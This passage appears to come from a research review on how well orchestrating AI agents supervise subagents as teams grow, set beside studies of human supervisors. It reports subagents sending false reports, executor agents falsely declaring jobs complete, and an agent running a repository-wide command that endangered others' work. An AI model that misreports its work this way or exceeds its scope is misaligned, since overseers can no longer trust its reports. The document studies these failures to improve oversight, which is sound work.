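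The agent could detect the lies because the scouts' areas overlapped. Suppose scout A reports that the north road takes 20 minutes and scout B reports 50. One of them is wrong, but the agent can't tell which. If scout C also reports 50, two independent reports contradict A. The agent can then distrust A on every later question, including those about roads that only A has seen. Anthropic compared each model with a simple rule that follows this procedure, and with another that averages all the reports even when they conflict.

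Newer models came closer to the rule that identifies the liar. As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. This is good evidence that newer models are better at becoming suspicious without being prompted, at least with four sources. However, the experiment scored decisions, and a model could notice a contradiction without working out what to do about it. The experiment also never varied the number of scouts. Orchestrators usually give subagents separate parts of a job to avoid duplicating work, so the orchestrator of a large team may receive a false report without a true one that contradicts it.

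A companion experiment shows that suspicion can also do harm. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, but facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance. In this experiment, the group needed to believe the agent with the unusual report. An orchestrator that dismissed every report at odds with two others would catch the lying scout but also discard the decisive fact.

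### From 10 agents to 80

Anthropic also varied team size directly by having groups of 10 to 80 agents build a browser-based text fantasy game. The agents had 12 hours and shared a forum and a code repository. One version of the instructions told them to form teams, another specified the teams, and a third appointed one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

Programmers submit a finished change as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the shared version of the program. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents merged a steeply falling share of their pull requests as the teams grew from 10 agents to 80. At 80 agents, the Sonnet team opened 876 pull requests and the Opus team 980, and both left most of them open. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

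Newer models merged most of what they proposed even with 80 agents. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate while doing substantial work on files that other agents had also written.

Appointing a chief executive made little difference. This result is discouraging for orchestrators, but it is limited because the chief received its role through a prompt and the other agents could still use the forum. Anthropic also averaged the merge rates over all three sets of instructions, so the rates do not show how well one chief managed 79 subordinates.

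Merge rate is also a poor measure of how well an agent supervises, since a reviewer who accepts everything has a 100% merge rate. None of the models produced a good game. The games did not run at human speed, and their interfaces made no sense to players.

Large teams did better where one agent's work did not depend on another's. Anthropic had 45 agents search a set of open-source programs for security flaws and review each other's findings, while a separate agent judged whether each flaw was real and new. The team, running on Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents searching assigned sections on their own found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were outside those sections, and within them the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The result fits Graicunas's exception for unconnected work, although Anthropic gives no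 error rate for the judging agent.

Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. This is evidence against the hub model's assumption that errors are independent. It also suggests that an orchestrator may miss its subagents' mistakes if it runs on the same model, because it may make the same misjudgments.

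### Finding the faulty step in a log

In another group of tests, a model reads the full log of a failed job and has to identify which agent caused the failure, and at which step. An orchestrator would have to do the same after opening its subagents' transcripts. This group of tests began with two collections from 2025, Who&When and TRAIL. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), Who&When contains 184 logs of failures whose causes human experts agreed on. Of these, 126 come from teams that a program assembled for each task, and 58 from Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and fixed roles.

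Researchers usually report step accuracy and agent accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines step accuracy as the share of logs in which the model identifies the exact step, and agent accuracy as the share in which the step it identifies belongs to the right agent. Agent accuracy is easier to achieve because one agent may take dozens of steps.

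*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports the newest scores, from November 2026. Luo, Ling and Fang reran older methods alongside their own on Who&When and on *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a larger collection of 1,140 failures that all arose naturally. The table compares the best result from any method tested with the simplest approach, which shows the model the whole log and asks what caused the failure.

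| Logs | Average steps | Model | Step accuracy, simple question | Step accuracy, best method | Agent accuracy, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, assembled teams | 8.7 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39.7% | 52.4% | 71.4% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 51.6 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.4% | 36.2% | 67.2% |
| LongRCA | 156 | GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.1% | 23.6% | 54.2% |

Accuracy is lower on longer logs, but the rows also differ in their systems and tasks, and the model in the last row is smaller. For Who&When, the researchers also gave the model the correct answer to the task, which makes mistakes easier to recognize.

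The instructions a model is given matter as much as the log it reads. On the Magentic-One logs, Sonnet 5.5 found the right step in 2 of 58 cases when simply asked, and in 17 when another method showed it the same full logs but guided its reasoning. It evidently had access to most of the information it needed, so a very low score on a plain question is weak evidence of what a model can find.

CoLFA shortens the log by working back from the final result through handoffs and repeated details, such as a figure that one agent produced and another used. It keeps the steps on this trail in detail and briefly outlines the rest. To test whether this helped, Luo and colleagues asked the same models the same question with the complete logs, which took 2.3 times as many tokens on LongRCA. Step accuracy fell from 21.8% to 17.9% for one model and from 23.6% to 19.3% for another. Even with the shortened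 logs, the models missed more than three quarters of the decisive steps.

In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest that models have trouble with long logs because, when they judge a log in one pass, they tend to settle early on a plausible cause and leave later evidence unexamined. An orchestrator could make the same mistake with the reports it receives by stopping after it finds one suspicious result.

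Some of the evidence may also be missing from the log. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be attributed reliably for this reason. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs with complete records. A model that could search these records named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When they hid the agents' inputs and the description of the system, agent accuracy fell to 54% and step accuracy to 17%.

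An orchestrator that reads only its subagents' reports has less information than either version of the model had. It knows what it asked each subagent to do, but not what the subagent's tools returned. Letting the model rerun parts of the job to test its suspicions raised step accuracy only to 33.3%.

A score of 100% may not be a sensible target. When experts first labelled the TraceElephant runs independently, their agreement on which step was at fault was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Labelling is difficult partly because one agent may invent a fact and the agent responsible for checking it may let it through. TraceElephant counts this as the checker's error, because the job could still have been saved at that point. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rejects the idea of a single correct cause and proposes accepting several perspectives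 on the same failure.

All these scores measure how well a model locates a fault it already knows exists, whereas a working orchestrator first has to suspect one. The tests also can't measure false alarms, because they contain only failed runs. The TraceElephant researchers recorded 380 runs but left out the 160 that succeeded. Including those runs and asking the model whether anything had gone wrong would have made the test much closer to supervision.

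### Is the limit disappearing or moving?

The table sets out how far each experiment goes towards the question of whether larger teams hide more faults from their orchestrators.

| Experiment | Varies team size | Plants faults | Measures noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Yes, up to 4 agents, or 9 on two models | No | No, task success and errors |
| Gao and colleagues, SwarmBench | No, the orchestrator decides | No | Partly, within the score for combining results |
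| Chen and colleagues, OrchestraBench | No, but varies the length of the chain | Yes | Indirectly, through recovery |
| Żywot and colleagues | No, always 3 subagents | No | No, task success |
| Anthropic, scouts | No, always 4 scouts | Yes, lies | Indirectly, through decisions |
| Anthropic, fantasy game | Yes, 10 to 80 agents | No | No, merged work |
| Who&When, LongRCA and TraceElephant | No | No | No, locating a known fault |

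No row has a plain "yes" in the first and last columns, so the evidence leaves room for two readings.

On an optimistic reading, better models are removing the limit. Teams of 80 agents overwhelmed Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but their successors merged most of the work with teams of the same size. Mythos 5 largely withstood a lying scout that misled the Sonnet models, and it was the only model whose groups usually used a fact that only one member knew. If such large improvements between models of the same family continue, any limit that researchers measure today will soon be out of date, and much of what looks like a general limit on team size will prove to be a weakness of older models.

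The other reading is that better models raise the limit on team size without removing it. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview kept up their merge rates by hardly working together, which avoided having to reconcile dependent work. Models have also improved less at locating faults than their gains in teamwork would suggest. With the CoLFA method, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the decisive step in 46.2% of the Who&When logs, about the same as the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash (46.7%), although disagreement over the labels may be lowering both scores. The theoretical hub model also supports this reading, since a lower miss rate allows a larger team but not an unlimited one.

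The second reading seems more likely for work whose parts depend on one another, because the number of possible conflicts keeps growing with the team. For independent work, the first reading may be right in practice if the limit rises above the size of any team people want to run. The largest team in these experiments had 80 agents, while Moonshot AI's system already runs up to 300 subagents on one task.

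## Reports from agent systems in use

Developers already run teams of far more than 80 agents, and most of what is known about those teams comes from the people who build or use them. A good report from these people can show that a failure happens and how it came about, but seldom how often it happens, because people rarely write up sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### Two status checks in one session

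Rahul Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, was using Claude Code to restructure part of a program when he began to find the session harder to follow than the code. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) reports that the orchestrator had started four subagents at once and their results were arriving out of order. Three of them took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes, and the fourth was still running. Those three would have taken about 25 minutes one after another, so delegating had saved time. Garg wanted to know the drawbacks, so he stopped the coding and asked the orchestrator to criticize its decision to delegate.

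The surprise came from a small step that Garg had barely noticed, when he agreed to the orchestrator's suggestion to check on the agents. The tool returned a subagent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, rather than a short status message, and put it in the orchestrator's context. A second status check did the same. If each transcript had 30,000 tokens (an invented figure), the two would take up as much room as 30 reports of 2,000 tokens. Garg distinguishes the price of the tokens, which the user pays once, from the clutter, which stays in the orchestrator's context on every later turn and makes the relevant text harder to pick out.

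He found two more problems. Two subagents were working on neighbouring parts of the program, so each had to learn the same code from scratch. Another ran a command that temporarily removes unsaved changes from the whole shared folder while other subagents were writing there, and it was only by luck that nothing broke.

Garg then added four rules to the standing instructions that Claude Code loads in every session:

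- Start two to four subagents in one wave. Before starting five or more, consider merging tasks that share files or conventions.
- Do not check on running subagents if the answer is already known, and do not fetch a full transcript to answer a simple question.
- Do not let subagents run commands that affect the whole repository while others are at work.
- If two tasks need the same files, combine them.

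He cautions that the article rests on one incident. He had no token count for each call, so the claim that the status checks used more tokens than the duplicated work is the orchestrator's assessment of its own mistake. He vouches only for the transcripts, the running times and the fact that the checks added a large, avoidable overhead. The thresholds suited his work with Claude Sonnet 5, and he has not tested them on other models.

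The rule of two to four subagents has even less support than these caveats suggest. The session that went wrong had four subagents, which the rule allows, and a status check on a single subagent would have brought in a transcript just as long. The duplicated learning is the only reason given to use fewer subagents, and it concerns waste, not supervision. Garg also did not report that the orchestrator missed any fault in a subagent's work. The incident shows that two careless calls can fill a supervisor's context, however many subagents it has.

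His second rule also has a drawback, because an orchestrator that never opened a transcript would protect its attention but miss any anomaly the reports left out. Having a fresh subagent read the transcript would protect the orchestrator's attention and still catch those anomalies, provided the subagent's own report is accurate.

### Failures in 1,062 runs

A much larger study appeared in October 2026. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 354 programming tasks to three coding tools: Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and Kimi Code, Moonshot AI's coding agent, with Kimi K3. Of these, 254 were long tasks, such as rebuilding a whole program from its documentation, and 100 were single repairs to existing software. Each tool did every task twice, once with subagents available and once without, for a total of 2,124 runs that cost more than $20,000.

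Two annotators independently read the complete record of each of the 1,062 runs with subagents available, including the subagents' transcripts, alongside the same tool's run without subagents. They found 804 coordination failures in 650 of the 1,062 runs (61%). Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77.

| Kind of failure | Number | Share of the 804 | Most common pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
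| Shared files and merging | 267 | 33.2% | One agent overwrites a file meant for delivery (120) |
| Managing subagents after delegation | 233 | 29.0% | A subagent stops before it has finished (128) |
| Dividing the work | 229 | 28.5% | Too many subagents use up the time or resources (154) |
| Passing on context | 75 | 9.3% | A new attempt repeats the old one without its findings (25) |

Agents writing to the same files at the same time accounted for 62.9% of failures in Codex, while a poorly balanced division of work accounted for 39.8% of failures in Claude Code.

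In the pattern closest to failed supervision, which Li and colleagues call "No Failure Takeover", a subagent fails and the main agent does not retry the work, reassign it or do it itself. The annotators found 42 cases, or 5.2% of all failures. In one, Claude Code was translating a small program into another language and had asked a subagent to look for inputs that the new version would handle wrongly. A temporary request limit cut the subagent off. The main agent never restarted the search or took it over, and the finished program passed 147 of 148 tests.

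The 5.2% is a share of all coordination failures, so it does not show how often orchestrators ignore failed subagents. The 42 cases occurred in at most 4% of the runs. Calculating a miss rate would require the number of times a subagent failed, which the published totals do not include. The main agent would have left 10% of these failures unrepaired if subagents failed 420 times, and 70% if they failed 60 times. The label also describes only what the main agent did, so the agent may have seen that the search had stopped and judged that the program was good enough.

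Other patterns also involve supervision. In 18 cases, the main agent declared the job complete without fully checking the combined result. One of these agents knew that the program's error messages differed from the original's but compared only the normal output. A test of reading ability would not detect this kind of failure, because the agent noticed the problem but did not act on it. In 25 more cases, the main agent failed to keep track of its subagents, either waiting for them needlessly or leaving finished results unused. Together with the 42 failures to take over, these cases make up about a tenth of all the failures.

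By contrast, the annotators recorded only one case of information being lost between agents, and three in which a handoff was too long to be useful. In one of those three, Claude Code put its subagents' findings into a brief of 80,000 characters, roughly 20,000 tokens. The subagent that received it investigated everything again and ran out of time before writing the program.

Finding only one lossy handoff among 804 failures is surprising if reports regularly leave out anomalies. Programming may be a favourable case, because the orchestrator can run the subagents' code instead of relying on their reports. But the annotators also started from visible episodes and symptoms, so they may have missed omissions that nobody ever discovered.

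Sometimes the main agent could not supervise its subagents while they worked. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, it handed 22 of seqtk's commands to 20 subagents in one batch and waited for all of them, assuming they had two hours. Two reported success within the next ten minutes, but the main agent could not use their results until the whole batch finished. The deadline stopped the other 18. The submitted program lacked several commands and passed 92 of 440 tests. Closer attention would not have helped while the main agent was waiting, but a delegation tool that delivered each report as it arrived would have given it a chance to step in.

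Retrying does not always help either. In another Claude Code run, the main agent relaunched a stalled design task four times with the same brief. Each replacement reread the source code without its predecessor's findings, and the deadline passed before any of them produced the required file.

The classification doesn't relate failures to the number of subagents. The tools started an average of 15.8 subagents on harder tasks and 6.7 on easy ones, so even if failures clearly rose with team size, the difficulty of the work might be the cause. The comparison with single agents measures task completion, not how well the orchestrator notices failures. Subagents raised Claude Code's completion rate on the longest tasks from 7.1% to 21.4%, which is only four more tasks out of 28, and lowered it on single repairs from 83% to 59%.

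Subagents also caught mistakes by the main agent. While Codex was writing a set of computer security exercises, one of its subagents worked out a mathematical condition that the main agent's code had to meet. The main agent corrected its method, and the code passed every check, which it had not done without subagents.

### Folding subagents back into one agent

Companies often build an agent for each department and put an orchestrator on top. In Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), Diane Sarkis argues that many of these companies would do better with a single agent that loads tools and specialist instructions, called skills, only when it needs them. In Anthropic's comparisons across "several enterprise deployments", this design frequently gave better results than either a team of subagents or one enormous prompt, and it often cost less and responded faster. One company that used about a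 dozen specialist subagents for customer service found that they made it hard to keep a consistent tone.

The evidence Anthropic presents is thin. The article names no customers and uses "several" and "frequently" instead of giving sample sizes and scores. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), from the trade site KIberblick, reports one number, from a customer who measured roughly double the speed after dropping the team. Neither speed nor tone shows whether the orchestrator had been overlooking its subagents' errors.

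The article's Japanese edition, Anthropic's *エージェントの構築* (2026), gives a reason that does concern supervision. Details get lost when agents exchange context, and an agent that has seen the result of every step can connect those results better than one that receives a series of summaries. Using a single agent avoids the loss between transcript and report but makes noticing problems harder. To match the orchestrator in the earlier example, the single agent would have to notice 60% of all anomalies while reading far more text and judging its own work.

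Anthropic accordingly still recommends subagents under any of three conditions:

- A single agent performs measurably worse because its context has become too full.
- Several tasks can run in parallel, each in a fresh context that nobody needs afterwards.
- A single agent has trouble choosing the right tools, or its instructions contradict one another.

It also lists verification among the things subagents do well. According to KIberblick, the article advises companies to divide work by the context it requires instead of by subject, and says a good reason to use a separate context is to have the work checked by an agent with no prior knowledge of it. Garg reached much the same conclusion about dividing work from his own session.

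Merging subagents can introduce new faults. In a customer-support example, the merged agent was faster but began answering a question about a delivery date without the lookup that the shipping specialist had done. Anthropic recommends merging one subagent at a time and running each test task repeatedly, since one such fault appeared in only one of two runs.

Anthropic sells the use of its models, so advice that reduces the work they do for each task costs it revenue in the short run. But the article also promotes the skills and tool search on Anthropic's platform and opens with a link to its migration kit, and KIberblick considers it partly advertising. Some outside evidence supports the article's advice. KIberblick cites the testing company Vals AI, which found in early October that agent teams hardly improved results and cost much more. In *Building an internal agent*, a developer describes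 often thinking that a company's agent needed subagents and finding a more natural alternative each time. The developer eventually used subagents in workflows controlled by ordinary code.

### Planners, judges and hundreds of workers

Cursor's account of its large agent teams is unusually useful because it includes the designs that failed. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how the company began with a flat structure, in which equal agents claimed tasks in a shared file. The agents held on to the file for so long that 20 of them did about as much work as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks because no agent was responsible for the whole project.

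Cursor then separated the roles. A planner laid out the work, an executor directed the workers, and an independent judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the job was finished. This solved most of the coordination problems, but every cycle had to wait for the slowest worker. The next version therefore had the executor do the planning too, and it dropped the judge because agents seemed to follow instructions well. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the executor then paused at random, stopped starting agents, did the work itself, merged workers' changes badly and declared the job complete when it was not.

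Lin attributes this to the executor having too many jobs. It had to plan, explore, research, start tasks, check on workers, review code, edit, merge and decide when to stop. This is the clearest description in these reports of an orchestrator's supervision breaking down, but Lin does not say at how many workers the breakdown began. Cursor had also just removed the judge, which was meant to catch premature claims of completion, so the effect of its removal is hard to separate from the effect of the executor's many jobs.

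In the design that followed, planners do no coding. A planner whose part of the job is too large starts other planners for pieces of it, and they can do the same. Each worker has its own copy of the code and sends one handoff to the planner that requested the task. The handoff describes the work done, along with any concerns, deviations and unexpected findings. Asking for these explicitly should mean that reports leave out fewer anomalies, although Lin does not measure this. The design also fits an observation in Anthropic's August study that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another like tools, with a defined request and answer, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as lasting colleagues.

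Cursor had made one agent, the integrator, responsible for quality and merging, but removed it after hundreds of workers ended up queuing behind it. The company also stopped requiring every saved change to be free of errors, because a single typing mistake could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. Lin describes the remaining error rate as small and constant, without giving a figure, and recommends a final round of repairs before release.

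Under this policy, when one agent overlooks a fault, a later agent often runs into it. That works for faults that stop the program from compiling, but less well for less obvious ones, such as code that gradually uses up a computer's memory. Lin says a person would notice that kind of fault, but the agents did not always.

In July 2026, Cursor ran its old and new systems on the same job, rebuilding the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system saved 68,000 changes in two hours and accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts, and Cursor had to pause it. One file had 7,771 conflicts involving 1,173 agents. The old system's planners, unaware of one another, also duplicated work, and the program contained three separate packages for the database's query language. The new system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours.

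Test scores could hide this kind of waste. When Claude Fable 5 did the planning, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

The new system uses several kinds of reviewer. One sees a worker's full transcript, another sees only its output, and a third sees only the code. Some run on different models. Lin reports that no reviewer catches everything but their strengths add up, and suspects that they contributed greatly to the quality of the runs. A reviewer with the transcript can find what a handoff omits, and one on a different model is less likely to miss the same faults as the worker. But Cursor changed many things between the two systems, including how it stores code, and it did not publish how many faults each reviewer caught or how much sound work each rejected. Cursor also sells coding agents, so it benefits from a favourable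 comparison.

Cursor's conclusions have also changed quickly. In January, Lin wrote that workers could already handle merge conflicts themselves. By July, the workers were "bad at this", tending to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own, and Cursor had assigned the task to a neutral agent. Both statements may be true of the models and jobs at the time, which is a good reason not to treat either as a general finding.

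Moonshot AI has published less about how its system, Agent Swarm, fails. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls Agent Swarm the most openly documented industrial case of a trained orchestrator. Moonshot trains the orchestrator by reinforcement learning and leaves the subagents' model unchanged. It designed one of its measures to distinguish real parallel progress from work that only looks parallel. KDnuggets' *I Tried Kimi Agent and Here’s What I Found* credits the company with describing two of its own failures, including "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator hands out work that then fails to run in parallel. Both the measure and this failure concern speed, so an orchestrator could score well on the measure and avoid serial collapse while still accepting every false report it received.

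Moonshot AI compares the orchestrator to a football coach who sees the whole field, but subagents report only their key conclusions, so the orchestrator mostly learns about their work after it is done. In one of the company's examples, 20 subagents each write an ending to the same novel in a different literary style. This work suits a large team because the endings don't need to be consistent with each other. The example therefore gives little evidence of how the orchestrator would cope with 20 reports that had to agree.

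### What counts as a team of 100

Reports of this kind also lack a common way to count subagents. On the hardest of Li and colleagues' long tasks, Claude Code started an average of 134 subagents per run and Kimi Code 67. But at the busiest moment, Claude Code had about 25 running and Kimi Code 37. The total better indicates how many reports the orchestrator must take in, and the peak better indicates how much it must follow at once.

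Reports on the translation of Bun have the same problem. Anthropic wrote of hundreds of agents and about 750,000 lines of code, while The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives 64 instances and more than a million lines. Both agent counts could be right if 64 agents ran at a time, but a reader plotting faults against team size would not know which to use.

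In a layered system, neither number is the span of control. Most of Cursor's runs peaked at several hundred agents, but these were spread over a tree of planners, and Lin does not state how many workers reported to each planner. The closest figure is in a sample instruction to generate 20 to 100 tasks, which Cursor found worked better than asking for "many".

Teams of this size are also far from typical. The Decoder cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The developers who report on hundreds of agents are mostly testing the limits of the approach, with engineers who watch the logs and change the design whenever it fails. A company that ran as many agents without those engineers could expect worse supervision.

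Li and colleagues have released all their runs and annotations, so other researchers could count how many subagents failed in each run and what share of those failures the main agent left unrepaired. Comparing runs of similar difficulty would give a first estimate of whether that share rises with the number of subagents.

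## Studies of human supervisors with more or fewer people to watch

Hospital records let researchers compare supervisors who watch few people with those who watch many, over hundreds of thousands of cases, far more than anyone has collected for orchestrating agents. In the United States, one anesthesiologist often directs anesthesia for several operations at once. A nurse anesthetist or another trained clinician stays with each patient throughout, and the anesthesiologist moves between rooms.

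### Anesthesiologists with one to four operations

*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns et al., 2022) used records from 23 American hospitals from 2010 to 2017 to examine whether patients fare worse when their anesthesiologist covers more operations at once. Burns and colleagues used sign-in and sign-out times to calculate the average number of operations each patient's anesthesiologist was covering during that patient's surgery. For example, if the anesthesiologist covered two operations for the first hour of a two-hour surgery and four for the second, the average was 3.

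They then matched patients so that the groups were alike in health, type of operation and hospital. This left 578,815 adults who had major surgery other than heart surgery. For 48,555 of them, the anesthesiologist covered no other operation. The outcome was death within 30 days or one of six kinds of major complication, such as bleeding, infection or heart trouble. The baseline was patients whose anesthesiologist covered between one and two operations.

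| Operations covered at once | Patients | Death or major complication | Odds relative to the baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | 1 (baseline) |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1.04 (1.01–1.08) |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 1.15 (1.09–1.21) |

One more patient in every 145 was harmed in the third row than in the first. The rate rose faster at wider spans, by 0.19 percentage points from the first row to the second and by 0.50 from the second to the third. 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarizes medical research, reports that the odds of harm were 10% higher at the widest span than at the next widest, a statistically significant difference.

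The University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload* attributes the increase to wider coverage, but the study cannot establish that. Matching accounts only for differences that appear in the records. A hospital may assign each anesthesiologist more rooms on days when it is also short of nurses, and the nurse shortage could have caused the harm. The study could also underestimate the effect of wider coverage. Sachin Kheterpal, an anesthesiologist at the university, said that covering four rooms should be reserved for cases where it seems safe. If hospitals already did this, patients in the group with the widest coverage were probably healthier than their records suggest, which would make the true effect larger. The researchers want others to replicate the result, which covers only certain kinds of surgery.

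Deaths and complications are also an indirect measure of supervision quality, because many of them would have happened whoever was supervising. As an invented example, suppose that 4% of patients would have died or had complications under any supervisor, and that another 3% developed a problem that an anesthesiologist could have stopped. The rise from 5.06% to 5.75% would then mean that anesthesiologists stopped 65% of those problems at the narrower span and 42% at the wider one. If 8% of patients instead of 3% had developed such a problem, the same rise would mean a drop from 87% to 78%. A large change in supervision can therefore produce only a small change in outcomes.

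### Overlooking a problem or being in another room

An anesthesiologist supervising more rooms may notice less, or may be with another patient when needed. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts*, studied how often too few anesthesiologists would be free. In a year of records from 24 operating rooms at one hospital, they marked the minutes when a patient needs an anesthesiologist in the room, for example while losing consciousness or waking up. They counted a lapse whenever more patients needed an anesthesiologist than there were anesthesiologists for at least five minutes.

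There would have been a lapse on 35% of days with one anesthesiologist for every two rooms, and on 99% of days with one for every three. These lapses were calculated, and in practice many would only have delayed an operation. The calculation also assumes that any anesthesiologist can step in for any other, which makes lapses look rarer than they would be. In a later review, *Larger anesthesia practitioner per operating room ratios are needed*, Dexter, Epstein and Titler (2024) concluded that 24 rooms need at least 14 anesthesiologists to cover every critical event on over 90% of days, which is at most 1.7 rooms each.

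Overlaps increase faster than the number of rooms. If each room needs the anesthesiologist for a random 10% of the time, two or more rooms need attention at once 1% of the time with two rooms, 2.8% with three and 5.2% with four. Real operations overlap more often because so many start together. When Epstein and Dexter left out critical moments up to 8 a.m., the share of days with lapses at three rooms per anesthesiologist fell from 99% to 14%, but only to 62% once they counted the staff needed to cover breaks. Staggering start times would therefore prevent most lapses only if the hospital also had extra staff for breaks.

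An orchestrating agent seldom has this problem, since its subagents' finished reports can wait. To the extent that the supervisor's absence explains the extra complications in Burns and colleagues' data, their result is a poor guide to orchestrators. However, a subagent about to do something irreversible, such as deleting files, does need its supervisor at that moment.

### Watching heart monitors

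Telemetry technicians do work closer to an orchestrator's. They watch the heart rhythms of many hospital patients on a screen and alert staff when something looks wrong. *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which 42 technicians and nurses watched different numbers of patients, one of whom had a simulated cardiac arrest. The number of patients each person watched was randomly assigned, so easier patients or short-staffed days can't explain a difference in how quickly they responded.

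The experiment directly measures how well people notice problems, which makes it more relevant here than much larger studies of patient outcomes. AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US government health agency, cites research in which people responsible for more than 40 patients were significantly slower to identify serious heart rhythm disturbances. The site also warns that watching many screens at once may be mesmerizing and reduce vigilance.

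At the Cleveland Clinic, one technician watches up to 48 patients, according to Medical Xpress (2016). The clinic's monitoring unit received orders to monitor 99,048 patients and sent nurses 410,534 notifications. The hospital's emergency team responded to 3,243 patients, 979 of whom had shown a change in heart rhythm or rate in the previous hour. Fierce Healthcare's *Off-site cardiac monitoring activates intervention one hour earlier* reports that the unit correctly alerted the team to 772 (79%) of these events.

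This catch rate was measured in ordinary work, and agent developers have not published one like it for their orchestrators. However, it has no accompanying false-alarm rate. About 197,000 of the notifications concerned heart rhythm or blood pressure, so the great majority did not precede an emergency, though some may have prevented one. The figures also come from a single staffing rule, so we can't tell from them whether a technician with 24 patients would have caught more than 79%. The clinic did reduce the load by setting new standards for who needed monitoring. Under them, the number of monitored patients fell by an average of 15.5% a week, although the hospital was as full as before.

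Anesthesiologists run short of time with three rooms, while technicians work with 48 patients. A technician gets the same kind of signal from every patient and only has to pass on a warning, whereas an anesthesiologist has to go to the patient and act. The number of agents an orchestrator can oversee would likewise depend on whether it only flags problems or also investigates and repairs them.

### Directing several robots

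In the robot teams described earlier, performance per robot declined smoothly as teams grew, which suggests that supervision does not break down at any particular team size. A designer can still try to make better use of the operator's attention.

*Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) describes software that picks the robot most in need of a human operator. The software learns from which robots the operator chooses to control when there are few enough to watch at once. With a larger fleet, it predicts which robot the operator would choose after looking at every one. The software improved results in a simulated navigation task with 12 participants.

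The experiment measured how well people steered the robots, not how many faults they noticed. Software trained in this way also copies the operator's priorities, so if an operator never worries about a robot moving smoothly in the wrong direction, the software will not learn to flag it. An orchestrator that ranks its subagents' reports by how urgent they seem could likewise overlook a confident report of work that was never done.

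### People miss what they rarely see

Most subagent reports are presumably sound, and people are bad at finding rare things. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images that somewhat resembled X-rays of luggage. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that the searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

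Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with pictures of 3 to 18 everyday objects. Twenty young adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer, and half of them could press a key to take back their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction | False alarms, no correction | Missed, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

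False alarms fell as misses rose. In the signal-detection model, the uncorrected rates give a *d′* of about 3.7 in all three rows, while the threshold rises from about 2.5 to 3.2. So people seem to have distinguished tools from other objects equally well throughout, but needed stronger evidence to report a tool when tools were rare. This calculation rests on group averages and only about 17 false alarms, so it is suggestive at most.

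Fleck and Mitroff argue instead that participants got so used to answering "no" that they gave that answer before they could stop themselves. With the correction key, participants took back many of these answers, and rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect on misses.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, June 2026) gives a third account of why people miss rare targets. Its 60 participants searched for a letter T among Ls and, after a quarter of the searches, reported whether they had been thinking about something else. They missed more targets when their minds wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity.

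A language model does not press keys in haste or let its mind wander. If those are the main reasons people miss rare errors, rarity should harm an orchestrator much less than it harms a person. The orchestrator's threshold for flagging an error could still shift, since a model that has just accepted 99 reports has 99 favourable verdicts in its context when it reads the next.

The rarity of faults is also separate from span. Doubling the number of subagents leaves the share of faulty reports unchanged if the new ones are as good as the old, but better subagents make faults rarer. With the miss rates in the table, a supervisor checking 1,000 reports would miss 19 of 100 faults at a 10% fault rate and about 6 of 20 at a 2% rate, which is a larger share but fewer faults.

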